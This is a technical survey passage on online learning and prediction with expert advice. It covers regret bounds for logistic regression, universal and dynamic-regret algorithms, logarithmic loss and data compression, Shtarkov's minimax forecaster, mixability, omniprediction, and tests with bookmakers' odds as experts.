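The weights no longer have a simple formula, as they do in linear regression, so the forecaster has to approximate the average by random sampling. Foster and colleagues call their algorithm polynomial-time but not practical. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives that algorithm's worst-case running time as order B¹⁸n³⁷ and reduces it to B³n⁵. The new method uses the normal starting weights, which spread over the whole space, so the sampler doesn't have to handle the edge of a ball. The logarithm of the weights is also curved everywhere, which makes sampling faster. The sampler starts each round from the previous round's samples, and the forecaster moves the final probability slightly towards ½ so that a sampling error cannot produce an enormous loss.

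*Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) gives an algorithm called AIOLI that needs less computation. It replaces past losses with quadratic approximations and, much like the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, adds a term for the current input before minimizing. Its regret is of order dB ln n.

The table compares the orders of growth, with constants left out and d treated as fixed in the running times. The last two columns use d = 10, B = 10 and n = 10,000.

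| Method | Regret | Total time | Regret in the example | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | B√n | n | 1,000 | 10⁴ |
| Online Newton step | d e^B ln n | n | 2,000,000 | 10⁴ |
| AIOLI | dB ln n | nB² | 921 | 10⁶ |
| Foster and colleagues | d ln(Bn) | B¹⁸n³⁷ | 115 | 10¹⁶⁶ |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | d ln(Bn) | B³n⁵ | 115 | 10²³ |

Even the new figure of 10²³ is far too large to be practical, though it is a worst-case bound and sampling may be faster on real data. For now, AIOLI is the only method in the table that is fast, avoids the factor e^B, and keeps the regret logarithmic in n.

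Sometimes there is no natural limit B on the length of w. If a linear rule classifies every example correctly, making w longer always lowers its loss, and the best loss in hindsight approaches zero as the length of w goes to infinity. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that in this case, once B is large enough, the regret of their mixture stops depending on B and grows only with the logarithm of 1/margin, where the margin is the gap that the best rule leaves between the two classes. As B goes to infinity, the forecast becomes a vote in which each direction that separates the past examples has equal weight.

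When inputs are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, the bound might not have to depend on the length of w. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (2026) lists as an open problem whether there is a logarithmic bound that depends only on d and n.

### When the curvature is unknown

The online Newton step needs η in advance. If the forecaster's guess is too high, the gradient-direction inequality may fail, and if it is too low, the bound grows in proportion to 1/γ. The forecaster can instead run several copies with guesses of 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to about 1/n, and combine their predictions. For n = 10,000 this takes about 14 copies, one of which uses a guess within a factor of two of the true η.

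Combining the copies with a standard method for convex losses could add regret of order √n and ruin the result. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptivity and Universality*, describe a solution from 2022 that uses a combining rule with a more refined guarantee. Let r_t = g_t·(w_t − wᵢ), where wᵢ is the choice of copy i in round t, and let R be the sum of the r_t². The rule keeps the sum of the r_t below about √(CR), where C is small. By the gradient-direction inequality, the extra loss from combining is then at most

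√(CR) − (γ/2)R ≤ C/(2γ),

however large R becomes. The curvature of the loss absorbs the cost of not knowing the curvature. If the loss turns out to have none, the regret is still only of order √n.

The first algorithm of this type, MetaGrad, dates from 2016. Current ones guarantee regret of order √n for convex losses, d ln n for exp-concave losses and ln n for strongly convex losses, all at once. If the losses are smooth, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm UniGrad replaces n in these bounds with V, the sum over rounds of the largest squared change in the gradient from one loss to the next. V can be of order n, but it stays bounded if the losses soon stabilize. One version of UniGrad needs only one gradient per round, although it still runs order ln n copies.

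### Experts that move

A fixed u is a weak standard if conditions change, as the best coefficients for forecasting electricity demand may over the years. The forecaster can instead compete with a moving sequence u₁, …, u_n, and its regret then depends on the path length P, the total distance |u₂ − u₁| + … + |u_n − u_(n−1)|. For general convex losses, the optimal regret is of order √(n(1 + P)). Exp-concave losses allow regret of order n^(1/3)P^(2/3), times a factor that depends on d.

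Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a simple derivation in *From Switching to Dynamic Regret*. They replace the moving expert with one that stays still for long stretches and jumps occasionally, always within about h of the original. The replacement needs about P/h jumps. An algorithm that can restart has regret of about d ln n against it on each stretch, or dP/h in total if we ignore logarithms.

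The replacement also changes the expert's loss. If the jumping path is chosen without care, the change is proportional to h in each round, and the best h gives regret of order √(dnP), no better than the rate for convex losses. Wang and colleagues choose the jumps at random, so that the jumping expert's expected position is the moving expert's position. The first-order changes then cancel in expectation, leaving a change of only about h² per round. Balancing dP/h against nh² gives h = (dP/n)^(1/3) and regret of order d^(2/3) n^(1/3) P^(2/3). The forecaster never has to generate the random path, which is used only in the proof.

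Research on the dimension factor has progressed quickly. The last column omits constants and logarithms and uses d = 10, n = 10,000 and P = 1, for which the convex bound is 141.

| Result for exp-concave losses | Dimension factor | Regret in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baby and Wang, 2022 | d^(10/3) | 46,000 |
| Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama, 2025 | d | 215 |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | d^(2/3) | 100 |
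| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | d^(1/3) | 46 |

Zhang, Zhao and Sugiyama (2025), in *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses*, use exponential weights over all parameter vectors and mix a fraction 1/n of the starting distribution back in after every round, so that no region loses all its weight. Because their method relies on mixability, it can use η = 1 for logistic regression instead of e^(−B).

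Li and colleagues also prove that the factor d^(1/3) is optimal up to logarithms when n is at least of order d². In their lower bound, each loss depends on only one coordinate, so the forecaster has to learn about the d coordinates separately while they all keep changing. An AI research system did nearly all of this work, and Li and colleagues reviewed it. Wang and colleagues show that strongly convex losses need no dimension factor.

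Discounting old losses takes less computation. A loss from k rounds ago is weighted by β^k, with β slightly below 1. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction with Applications to Curved Losses and Adam* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AIOLI and obtains a bound against moving experts in logistic regression without the factor e^B.

### From regret to error rates

The regret bounds hold for any sequence, so they also hold when the losses come from independent random examples. The aim is then usually to find one vector w with low expected loss F(w) on a new example. The forecaster can run through n examples once and output the average w̄ of w₁, …, w_n.

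Since w_t depends only on earlier examples, its expected loss in round t is the expected value of F(w_t). So for any fixed u, the average of F(w_t) over the rounds exceeds F(u) by at most regret/n in expectation. By convexity, F(w̄) is no greater than that average. Regret of order d ln n therefore gives an excess error of order (d ln n)/n, compared with 1/√n for general convex losses. In the ten-dimensional example with a million examples, the bound is 0.00012, compared with 0.0005 for gradient descent.

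This bounds only the expected error, and an unlucky sample could do much worse. Mehta shows that exp-concavity limits the bad luck as well. Let X be the difference between the losses of some w and the best vector on a random example. If X never exceeds M in size, then

E[X²] ≤ 4(1/η + M) E[X].

A vector that is nearly optimal on average therefore rarely has a loss much different from the best vector's, so chance has little effect. With probability 1 − δ, the online Newton step has an excess error of order d(ln n + ln(1/δ))/n.

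The factor ln n comes from predicting in sequence. Under mild further conditions, choosing the w with the smallest total loss on the whole sample gives an expected excess error of order d/n. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Mehta splits the data into about ln(1/δ) parts, finds the best vector for each part, and uses fresh data to choose among them. The chosen vector has excess error of order d ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ.

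To come within ε of the best vector, the online Newton step needs about d/ε examples and d³ operations per example, or d⁴/ε operations in total. In 2013 Koren asked whether any method could do better. LightONS needs about d³/ε operations when ε is at most of order 1/d, which is a hundred times fewer for d = 100. Its inventors conjecture that no algorithm can improve on d³/ε, but the best proven lower bound is d²/ε.

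## Logarithmic loss, data compression and the comparison of losses

Apart from rounding, a forecaster's total logarithmic loss, measured in bits, is the length of the file a compressor could produce from its forecasts. If the forecaster gives the whole sequence probability P, the file takes log₂(1/P) bits, plus at most two bits for rounding. The regret is the number of extra bits compared with the best expert's file.

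### Probabilities as code lengths

Arithmetic coding turns forecasts into files. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each symbol, it divides the interval in proportion to the forecaster's probabilities and keeps the part for the symbol that occurred.

Suppose the forecaster assigns probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 to a 1 in three successive rounds, and the outcomes are 1, 1 and 0. If the lower part of the interval always represents a 1, the interval shrinks to [0, 1/2), then to [0, 1/3), and finally to [1/4, 1/3). Its width is 1/12, the product of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes. The coder then writes enough binary digits to identify a number inside the interval. Four digits, 0100, suffice because every binary fraction that begins 0.0100 lies between 1/4 and 5/16. The forecaster's total loss is log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits.

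The decoder runs the same forecaster. It reads a number below 1/2, so the first symbol was a 1, and it passes that symbol to the forecaster to get the next probability. This works because the forecaster uses only earlier symbols. The encoder rounds to whole digits only once per file, so a symbol with probability 0.99 adds only 0.0145 bits, whereas a code with a separate codeword for each symbol would need at least one bit.

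Conversely, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that any uniquely decodable code defines a probability distribution, in which a sequence with a codeword of length b has probability proportional to 2^(−b). Choosing a code is therefore equivalent to choosing a forecaster. With ten compressors as experts, the weighted average forecaster uses at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the best of them, regardless of file size.

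The same calculation applies to betting. Suppose a gambler divides all their money among the horses in each race in proportion to the forecaster's probabilities. Each race multiplies the money by the probability given to the winner times the winner's odds. The odds are the same for everyone, so they cancel when we compare two gamblers, and someone who bet with the best expert's probabilities would end with exp(regret) times as much money. One bit of regret therefore leaves the gambler with half as much as the best expert's probabilities would have earned. Takeuchi and Barron (2024) similarly use a single distribution for coding, prediction and gambling.

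### The Bayes mixture

At η = 1, the largest learning rate that logarithmic loss allows, expert i's weight exp(−Lᵢ) is the product of the probabilities that it gave to the outcomes so far. Call this product Pᵢ. With starting weights qᵢ that add up to 1, the expert's share of the weight is

qᵢPᵢ / (q₁P₁ + … + q_N P_N).

This is Bayes' rule. If one of the experts' distributions had generated the data, and qᵢ were the prior probability that it was expert i's, this share would be the posterior probability. The regret bound holds for every sequence, whether or not one of these distributions generated it.

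Under logarithmic loss the forecaster's loss equals the mix loss in every round, and the mix losses add up as before, so

total loss = −ln(q₁P₁ + … + q_N P_N).

The forecaster's file is therefore exactly as long as the code for the mixture of all the experts' distributions.

For example, let A always predict 0.8 and B always predict 0.3, with equal starting weights, and let the outcomes be 1, 1 and 0. Then A gives the sequence a probability of 0.128 and B gives it 0.063, for an average of 0.0955. The forecaster gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.550, 0.664 and 0.262, whose product is also 0.0955, so its loss is 3.39 bits. A's loss is 2.97 bits, so the regret is 0.42 bits, within the bound of one bit.

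A simpler way to use N compressors is to try them all, keep the shortest file and add log₂ N bits to record which one produced it. The code from the equal-weight mixture is never longer than that, because the mixture's sum contains the best expert's term and all the others. The mixture also needs only one pass through the data.

### Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule

Suppose the experts are all the constant forecasts θ between 0 and 1 for a sequence of zeros and ones. If the sequence has k ones in n rounds, expert θ gives it the probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). The best expert in hindsight is θ = k/n.

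Averaging over all θ with equal weight gives the sequence the probability

1/((n + 1) × B),

where B is the number of sequences of length n with k ones. The formula has a simple reading. All n + 1 possible counts of ones are equally likely, and so are all sequences with the same count. For seven ones in ten rounds, B is 120, so the code spends log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits on the count and log₂ 120 = 6.91 bits on the arrangement.

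Nobody has to compute an integral to use this mixture. After m rounds with k ones, its probability for another 1 is

(k + 1)/(m + 2),

which is Laplace's rule. Krichevsky and Trofimov put more weight on constants near 0 and 1, with a density of 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). Their rule predicts

(k + ½)/(m + 1).

After a single 1, Laplace's rule gives another 1 a probability of 0.667 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives it 0.75. The table shows the total loss in bits over ten rounds, which doesn't depend on the order of the ones.

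| Ones in ten rounds | Best constant | Laplace | Krichevsky–Trofimov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.00 | 11.44 | 12.02 |
| 7 | 8.81 | 10.37 | 10.84 |
| 9 | 4.69 | 6.78 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

Laplace's rule does better than Krichevsky and Trofimov's on balanced sequences and worse on lopsided ones. In long games, it does better when the share of ones is between about 11% and 89%, which is where its uniform density is higher than theirs.

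The worst case for Laplace's rule is a sequence of identical outcomes. Its regret is ln(n + 1) plus the logarithm of B(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k). That product is the probability of getting exactly k ones in n flips of a coin with bias k/n, so it is at most 1 and its logarithm is never positive. Hence

regret ≤ ln(n + 1),

with equality when all the outcomes are the same. For the other rule, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove

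regret ≤ ½ ln n + ln 2.

For n = 10,000 the bounds are 13.3 and 7.6 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule also has nearly the same regret on every sequence. For large n the regret lies between about ½ ln n + 0.23 and ½ ln n + 0.57 nats, a range of half a bit.

Without the small additions to the counts, a forecaster would predict the observed share k/m, so it would be certain of a 1 after seeing a single 1 and would incur an infinite loss if a 0 followed. Plug-in codes like this, which predict with the best-fitting parameter so far, can be inefficient even when infinite losses are not a problem. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* (Grünwald and de Rooij, 2005) shows that, for independent data and one-parameter families, the expected number of nats they waste grows like (c/2) ln n, where c is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the closest distribution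 in the family. For Bayes mixtures, the waste grows like (1/2) ln n whatever the data. Plug-in codes match this rate with yes-or-no outcomes, because the mean fixes the variance and so c = 1. But if a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, is used to model counts with twice that variance, the plug-in code wastes twice as much as the mixture.

### Shtarkov's minimax forecaster

For logarithmic loss, the minimax regret has an exact formula, which Shtarkov published in 1987. Let M(y) be the highest probability that any expert gives to the complete sequence y. Different sequences have different best experts, so the values M(y) usually add up to more than 1. Let C be their sum over all sequences of length n. Shtarkov's forecaster gives each sequence the probability

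M(y)/C.

Shtarkov's forecaster has regret ln M(y) − ln(M(y)/C) = ln C on every sequence y. The probabilities of any other forecaster also add up to 1, so that forecaster must give some sequence y less than M(y)/C, and its regret on that sequence exceeds ln C. The minimax regret is therefore exactly ln C. Statisticians call Shtarkov's forecaster normalized maximum likelihood.

With N experts, M(y) is at most the sum of their probabilities for y, so C is at most N, which again gives the bound ln N. C can be far smaller when the experts nearly agree. In a one-round game where two experts assign probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 to the outcome 1, C = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the minimax regret is 0.095, compared with ln 2 = 0.693.

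For the constant experts and ten rounds, C is 4.66, which gives a regret of 2.22 bits on every sequence. Seven ones then take 11.03 bits, more than under either simple rule, and ten ones take 2.22 bits, less than under both. Protection against the worst sequence costs a little on most of the others. As n grows, the minimax regret approaches

½ ln n + ½ ln(π/2).

In deriving this formula, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi sum M(y) over all sequences except the two whose outcomes are all the same. The omission makes no difference in the limit, but at n = 10 it would lower the answer from 2.22 to 1.41 bits.

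The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule matches the limiting formula unless nearly all outcomes are the same, in which case it loses an extra half bit. *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) shows more generally that normalized maximum likelihood, mixture and predictive codes can all reach the same total length, up to terms that vanish as n grows.

The mixtures are easier to use in practice. Shtarkov's forecaster requires every expert's predictions after every possible history, and the sum C can have exponentially many terms. It also requires n in advance, because its predictions depend on n. For example, after a first outcome of 1, it assigns another 1 a probability of 0.800 if the game lasts two rounds and 0.795 if it lasts three.

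### Larger families

Rissanen's result for smooth families with d parameters, a regret of about (d/2) ln n, comes with a constant. Roos and Rissanen, in *On Sequentially Normalized Maximum Likelihood Models*, give the approximation

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √(det I(θ)) dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the distribution changes with the parameters. The integral measures how many distinguishable distributions the family contains. For a coin, I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π, so the formula again gives ½ ln n + ½ ln(π/2).

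The constant term can substantially change the regret. A forecaster that learns the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in a file has d = 255. For a million bytes, (d/2) log₂ n is 2,541 bits, but the remaining terms subtract 836 bits, so the minimax regret is about 1,705 bits, or 213 bytes.

Forecasts that depend on recent outcomes need more parameters. Suppose each expert's prediction for the next bit depends on the previous r bits, so it has 2^r probabilities to choose. The forecaster can run a separate Krichevsky–Trofimov rule for each of the 2^r contexts. By Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound, its regret in bits is at most

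2^(r−1) log₂(n/2^r) + 2^r.

For r = 8 and n = 10,000 this is 933 bits, compared with 7.6 for constant forecasts. Using the last eight bits as context is therefore guaranteed to shorten the file only if the best such expert saves more than about 933 bits over the best constant. Under the minimum description length principle, statisticians choose between models on this basis.

Some families have no fixed number of parameters. One example is the set of all experts whose probability of a 1 never falls from one round to the next, as might suit a machine that wears out. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi handle such families by grouping the experts. They define the distance between two experts by taking the largest difference between the logarithms of their probabilities in each round, squaring these differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Let K(ε) be the number of experts needed so that every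 member of the family is within ε of one of them. Then for any ε > 0,

minimax regret ≤ ln K(ε) + 24 ∫₀^ε √(ln K(δ)) dδ.

The forecaster that achieves this bound uses Shtarkov's method within each group and a Bayes mixture over the groups. The first term is the regret from having to find the right group, and the second is the regret from competing with all the experts in that group.

For a family with d parameters whose probabilities stay away from zero, the bound gives (d/2) ln n to leading order. For the never-falling probabilities, it gives order n^(1/3) (ln n)^(2/3) if they stay between two fixed limits such as 0.01 and 0.99. Without such limits, the guarantee is of order n^(3/5) (ln n)^(2/5), though it relies on a crude treatment of extreme probabilities and may not be the best possible. Logarithmic loss therefore doesn't ensure logarithmic regret when the family is this rich.

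### Curvature measured against logarithmic loss

Logarithmic loss also provides the scale on which other losses are mixable. The comparison concerns proper losses, for which stating the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Write ℓ₀(p) and ℓ₁(p) for the losses after outcomes 0 and 1, and let

b(p) = (1 − p)ℓ₀(p) + pℓ₁(p)

be the expected loss when p is the true probability and the forecaster states it. This is the Bayes risk, the smallest expected loss that anyone can achieve. Let w(p) = −b″(p) be its curvature. If the truth is p and the forecaster says p + h for some small h, the expected loss rises by about ½w(p)h², so w measures the charge for small errors.

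Van Erven, Reid and Williamson (2012), in *Mixability is Bayes Risk Curvature Relative to Log Loss*, show that the largest learning rate for a proper loss is the smallest value of

(w for logarithmic loss) / (w for the loss in question)

over all p. The proof takes only a few lines. Since p is the best prediction when p is the truth, (1 − p)ℓ₀′ + pℓ₁′ = 0, and it follows that ℓ₀′ = pw and ℓ₁′ = −(1 − p)w. Substituting these into the general limit from the mixability section,

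η ≤ (ℓ₀″/ℓ₀′ − ℓ₁″/ℓ₁′) / (ℓ₀′ − ℓ₁′),

makes the terms in w′ cancel and leaves η ≤ 1/(p(1 − p)w(p)). For logarithmic loss, the Bayes risk is the entropy and w is 1/(p(1 − p)).

For square loss, b(p) = p(1 − p) and w = 2, so the ratio is 1/(2p(1 − p)). Its smallest value is 2, at p = ½, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

Hellinger loss is not proper. If the true probability is 0.7, the best prediction under Hellinger loss is 0.845. Relabelling the predictions so that the best one is always the true probability turns Hellinger loss into spherical loss, which equals 1 − p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) when the event happens. The ratio for spherical loss is (p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2)/(p(1 − p)). Its smallest value is √2, again the same as before relabelling.

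With several outcomes, van Erven and colleagues compare the two curvatures in every direction in which the probabilities can change. This gives a much shorter proof that the Brier loss allows η = 1. Let v be a direction, a list of changes vₖ that add up to zero. The Brier loss has curvature 2∑vₖ² and logarithmic loss has ∑vₖ²/pₖ, so the claim is that

2∑vₖ² ≤ ∑vₖ²/pₖ.

Let S be the sum of the absolute values |vₖ|. The positive and negative changes balance, so no single |vₖ| exceeds S/2, and therefore ∑vₖ² ≤ S²/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S² ≤ ∑vₖ²/pₖ. These two inequalities together prove the claim. Equality holds for the forecast (½, ½, 0, …, 0) and the direction (1, −1, 0, …, 0), so no larger η works.

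Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson (2023), in *The Geometry of Mixability*, describe the condition geometrically. Each loss has a set of loss pairs (a, b) that some prediction matches or beats on both outcomes. A loss is η-mixable exactly when its set, multiplied by η, can slide around inside the set for logarithmic loss, touching every point of the boundary without crossing it. This requires the scaled set to curve at least as tightly as the set for logarithmic loss at each point of contact, as a ball must to roll everywhere inside a bowl.

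### Optimality under logarithmic loss carries over

A forecaster who does well under one loss may do badly under another. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, proves that logarithmic loss is the safest choice in this respect. If an algorithm is optimal for an infinite sequence under logarithmic loss, it is also optimal for that sequence under every computable proper mixable loss. Optimal here means that the algorithm's total loss never exceeds that of an ideal strategy by more than some constant. The ideal strategy has unlimited computation time and achieves the smallest possible total loss, up to a constant.

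The proof rests on an inequality. If a proper loss is η-mixable, then for all predictions p and q

p exp(η(ℓ₁(p) − ℓ₁(q))) + (1 − p) exp(η(ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₀(q))) ≤ 1.

Suppose it failed for some p and q, and let two experts predict p and q, with nearly all the weight on p. By mixability, some prediction has a loss no greater than the mix loss under either outcome. If p is the true probability, the expected mix loss would be slightly below the expected loss of p, so this prediction would have a lower expected loss than p, and the loss function would not be proper.

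Suppose that an algorithm predicts p in some round and a rival predicts q. The two terms on the left of the inequality add to at most 1, so a new forecaster can use them as its probabilities for outcomes 1 and 0. Under logarithmic loss, the new forecaster gains on the algorithm exactly η times what the rival gains under the original loss. So if a rival can beat an algorithm by G under square loss, where η = 2, a forecaster can beat it by 2G under logarithmic loss.

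For example, suppose the algorithm always predicts 0.5, the rival always predicts 0.8, and eight of ten outcomes are 1. Under square loss, the rival's loss is 0.21 lower than the algorithm's in each of the eight rounds where the outcome is 1 and 0.39 higher in each of the other two, so its total loss is 0.90 lower. The new forecaster gives a 1 the probability 0.761 and a 0 the probability 0.229. Under logarithmic loss, its total loss is 1.80 lower than the algorithm's.

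The converse fails for square loss, and Laplace's rule is a counterexample. If every outcome is 0, the rule assigns the outcome 1 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Its total square loss is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 0.645, so the rule is optimal for this sequence under square loss. Its logarithmic loss is ln(n + 1), which grows without limit, while an expert who always predicts 0 has zero loss. Vovk uses predictions that shrink only slightly faster than 1/√t, which makes the gap under logarithmic loss grow almost as fast as √n.

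The difference arises when predictions are close to certain. Square loss is flat around a correct, confident prediction, so an unnecessary 1% of doubt adds only 0.0001 to the loss, compared with about 0.01 under logarithmic loss. Under Vovk's criterion for smooth losses, optimality under one loss carries over to all the others exactly when (1 − p)ℓ₀′(p) stays above some positive number. This quantity is 1 for logarithmic loss, but for square loss it is 2p(1 − p), which falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The sum of logarithmic and square loss also meets the criterion, because its value of this quantity is never below 1.

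Vovk concludes that people who compare prediction algorithms should prefer logarithmic loss to square or spherical loss. The theorem only partly supports this. It ignores additive constants, which can decide a comparison on a finite test set, and it covers optimal algorithms, whereas real comparisons usually involve suboptimal ones. The advantage also depends on predictions near 0 or 1. If all predictions stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the same algorithms are optimal under every smooth loss of this kind.

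*Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* replaces the entropy in the usual theory of mixability with other convex functions of the weights and shows that a key property of mixability still holds. Exponentials and logarithms are therefore less essential to constant regret than they seem.

### The cost of a confident error

The sensitivity that makes logarithmic loss selective also means that a single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 makes the total loss infinite. Vovk reports that state-of-the-art algorithms often have infinite average logarithmic loss on large test sets, that many people consider this unfair, and that some researchers think any reasonable loss function should be bounded.

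The infinite loss is appropriate for compression, since a coder that gives a symbol no share of the interval cannot encode it. In other uses it is less clear that one failure should outweigh thousands of good forecasts. If a medical test gives a probability of one in a million to an outcome that then occurs, its loss is 13.8, about the total for 20 forecasts of 0.5. Whether that is too much depends on what someone would have staked on the forecast.

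Several remedies keep the loss and change the forecasts.

- **Smoothing.** The Laplace and Krichevsky–Trofimov rules never predict 0 or 1. After a thousand zeros, the latter still gives a 1 a probability of 0.0005, so a surprise costs 11 bits.
- **Clipping.** The forecaster moves every probability below δ up to δ and every probability above 1 − δ down to 1 − δ. This costs at most −ln(1 − δ) in any round. With δ = 1/n and n = 10,000, the total cost is at most about 1, and no single loss exceeds 9.2.
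- **A cautious expert.** If an expert who always predicts 0.5 starts with 1% of the weight, a Bayes mixture never needs more than n + 6.7 bits for n binary outcomes, however badly the other experts do.

*Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) takes another route, for predictors that learn from past cases. A Venn predictor computes two probabilities for a new case, p₀ on the assumption that its label is 0 and p₁ on the assumption that it is 1. To merge them into one forecast p, one can equalize the regret after the two labels, which gives

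p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

The new case counts in both calculations, so p₁ is never 0 and p₀ is never 1, which keeps the logarithmic loss finite. If the predictor treats all m past cases as alike and k of them were ones, then p₀ = k/(m + 1) and p₁ = (k + 1)/(m + 1). The merged forecast is (k + 1)/(m + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

The other option is a bounded loss such as square loss. It is mixable, so it keeps the constant regret bound, but it assigns almost the same loss to a probability of 0.001 as to one of 0.00001.

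### One forecaster for many losses

A farmer and an airline may both use the same probability of frost but have different loss functions, because their mistakes have different costs. The methods described so far fix the loss first, so they can require different forecasts for different losses. For example, when experts with 90% and 10% of the weight predict 0 and 1 respectively, logarithmic loss requires a forecast of exactly 0.1, while square loss at η = 2 requires one between 0.132 and 0.213.

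For a finite list of proper mixable losses, a single forecaster can nevertheless keep its regret constant under all of them, as researchers showed in 2009. The inequality behind Vovk's theorem explains why. For every pair of an expert i and a loss ℓ, let the weight be

exp(η_ℓ × the forecaster's regret against i under ℓ so far),

where η_ℓ is the largest learning rate for ℓ. A large weight is now a bad sign. The inequality says that if the next outcome were 1 with probability p, and the forecaster predicted p, the total weight would not rise on average. If some p makes the new total the same for both outcomes, the total cannot rise whichever of them occurs. When the losses are continuous, such a p exists, except when predicting 0 or 1 already keeps the total from rising. With N experts and M losses, the total starts at NM and never exceeds it. No single weight can exceed it either, so under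 each loss

regret ≤ (ln N + ln M)/η_ℓ.

For ten experts, serving both square and logarithmic loss gives bounds of 1.5 and 3.0, where two separate forecasters would have 1.2 and 2.3.

This bound is useless if the list of losses is infinite. In October 2026, Liu, Luo and Ratliff, in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, determined what is possible for all mixable proper losses on yes-or-no outcomes at once. Their forecaster has regret of order

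n^(1/3) (ln N)^(2/3) / η_ℓ

under every such loss ℓ, up to a factor that depends on ln n. They also prove that no forecaster can improve on n^(1/3), apart from such factors, even against two experts.

The forecaster breaks each loss into simple decisions, in which a user acts only if the forecast probability of an event is at least v. The loss is 1 − v if the event happens and the user did not act, and v if the event doesn't happen and the user acted. Every mixable proper loss is a weighted combination of these threshold losses, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the prediction. The weight on threshold v is the curvature w(v), which is at most 1/(η_ℓ v(1 − v)) by van Erven and colleagues' result. The forecaster can therefore handle all the losses together with exponential weights over pairs of an expert and a threshold. With learning rate η, the exponential weights contribute about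 (ln N)/η to the regret, and the remaining error contributes about η² per round. Balancing these contributions over n rounds gives η = ((ln N)/n)^(1/3), which produces the stated rate.

The lower bound uses a loss that an opponent selects after seeing the outcomes. The game has K phases, each with its own true probability. One expert predicts slightly above that probability and the other slightly below, so in each phase one of them does better by chance. The opponent can then pick a loss that is strongly curved only around the probabilities where one expert was lucky, and each phase adds a constant amount to the regret. Under a loss fixed in advance, an expert's lucky and unlucky phases would largely cancel. For chance to matter, the experts must differ from the true probability by about √(K/n), and the K ranges of probability must not overlap, so K can be at most of order n^(1/3).

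Universality raises the regret bound well above the constant bounds. With ten experts and a million rounds, n^(1/3) (ln N)^(2/3) is 174, and the factor (ln n)^(2/3) in the proven bound raises it to about 1,000 before any constants. The square-root benchmark for the same game is 1,073, so the better rate helps only in longer games. Liu and colleagues limit the increase with a combined forecaster that keeps constant regret for any finite list of mixable proper losses named in advance, such as square and logarithmic loss, and the n^(1/3) rate applies only to the rest. The same forecaster has regret of order √n for a finite list of bounded losses that need not be mixable.

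Mixability makes the universal guarantee possible. Liu and colleagues show that no forecaster can keep its regret small under all bounded proper losses, even with two experts who predict x and x + ¼ for a number x announced in each round. The outcomes are coin flips, and each x depends on the earlier flips so that, in hindsight, a single threshold separates the rounds with ones from the rounds with zeros. Under the loss for that threshold, one of the experts makes no mistakes. The forecaster couldn't have known this threshold in advance, and its expected regret is at least n/12 under some loss of this kind. If each expert's prediction stays constant across rounds, a forecaster can keep its regret to order √n under all bounded proper losses at once.

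## Tests on real forecasts

Experiments on real data can show how close the aggregating forecaster's regret comes to its upper bound of (ln N)/η, and whether methods without a guarantee do as well. They cannot confirm or refute the bound itself, which has been proven.

### Bookmakers as experts

Vovk and Zhdanov tested their forecaster for the Brier loss on betting odds. Their football data covered 6,473 matches in five English competitions over the 2005/2006 to 2007/2008 seasons, with eight bookmakers as experts. Their tennis data covered 10,087 matches from 2004 to 2007, with four bookmakers as experts.

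Bookmakers quote odds instead of probabilities. Odds of 2.0 mean a winning stake of 1 returns 2.0, which suggests a probability of 1/2.0 = 0.5. The inverse odds for a match usually add up to slightly more than 1, and the excess reflects the bookmaker's margin. Vovk and Zhdanov removed this excess by dividing the inverses by their sum. For example, odds of 2.0, 3.4 and 3.8 have inverses of 0.500, 0.294 and 0.263, which add up to 1.057, so the forecast is 0.473, 0.278 and 0.249.

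After every match, Vovk and Zhdanov compared the forecaster's total loss with that of the best bookmaker up to that point. The largest difference was 1.16 for football, or 56% of the bound of ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and 1.20 for tennis, or 87% of the bound of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The results looked the same in a more realistic test where the forecaster did not update its weights between matches played at the same time.

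The 2009 journal version extended the football data to 8,999 matches and changed how the odds were converted to probabilities. It raised all the inverse odds for a match to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. For tennis odds of 1.25 and 4.0, dividing the inverse odds by their sum gives probabilities of 0.762 and 0.238, while the new formula gives 0.782 and 0.218. The new formula corrects for people betting too much on outsiders, a pattern known from racetrack betting. With it, the largest regret was 1.23 for football and 1.11 for tennis.

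In the journal version, the bookmakers' total losses in football ranged from 5,585.7 to 5,596.6. On average, a bookmaker picked at random would have lost 4.3 more than the best one, and the forecaster avoided most of that extra loss. But the new conversion formula lowered individual bookmakers' totals by up to 5.8 in football and 11.6 in tennis, so how the odds are converted could matter more than the regret.

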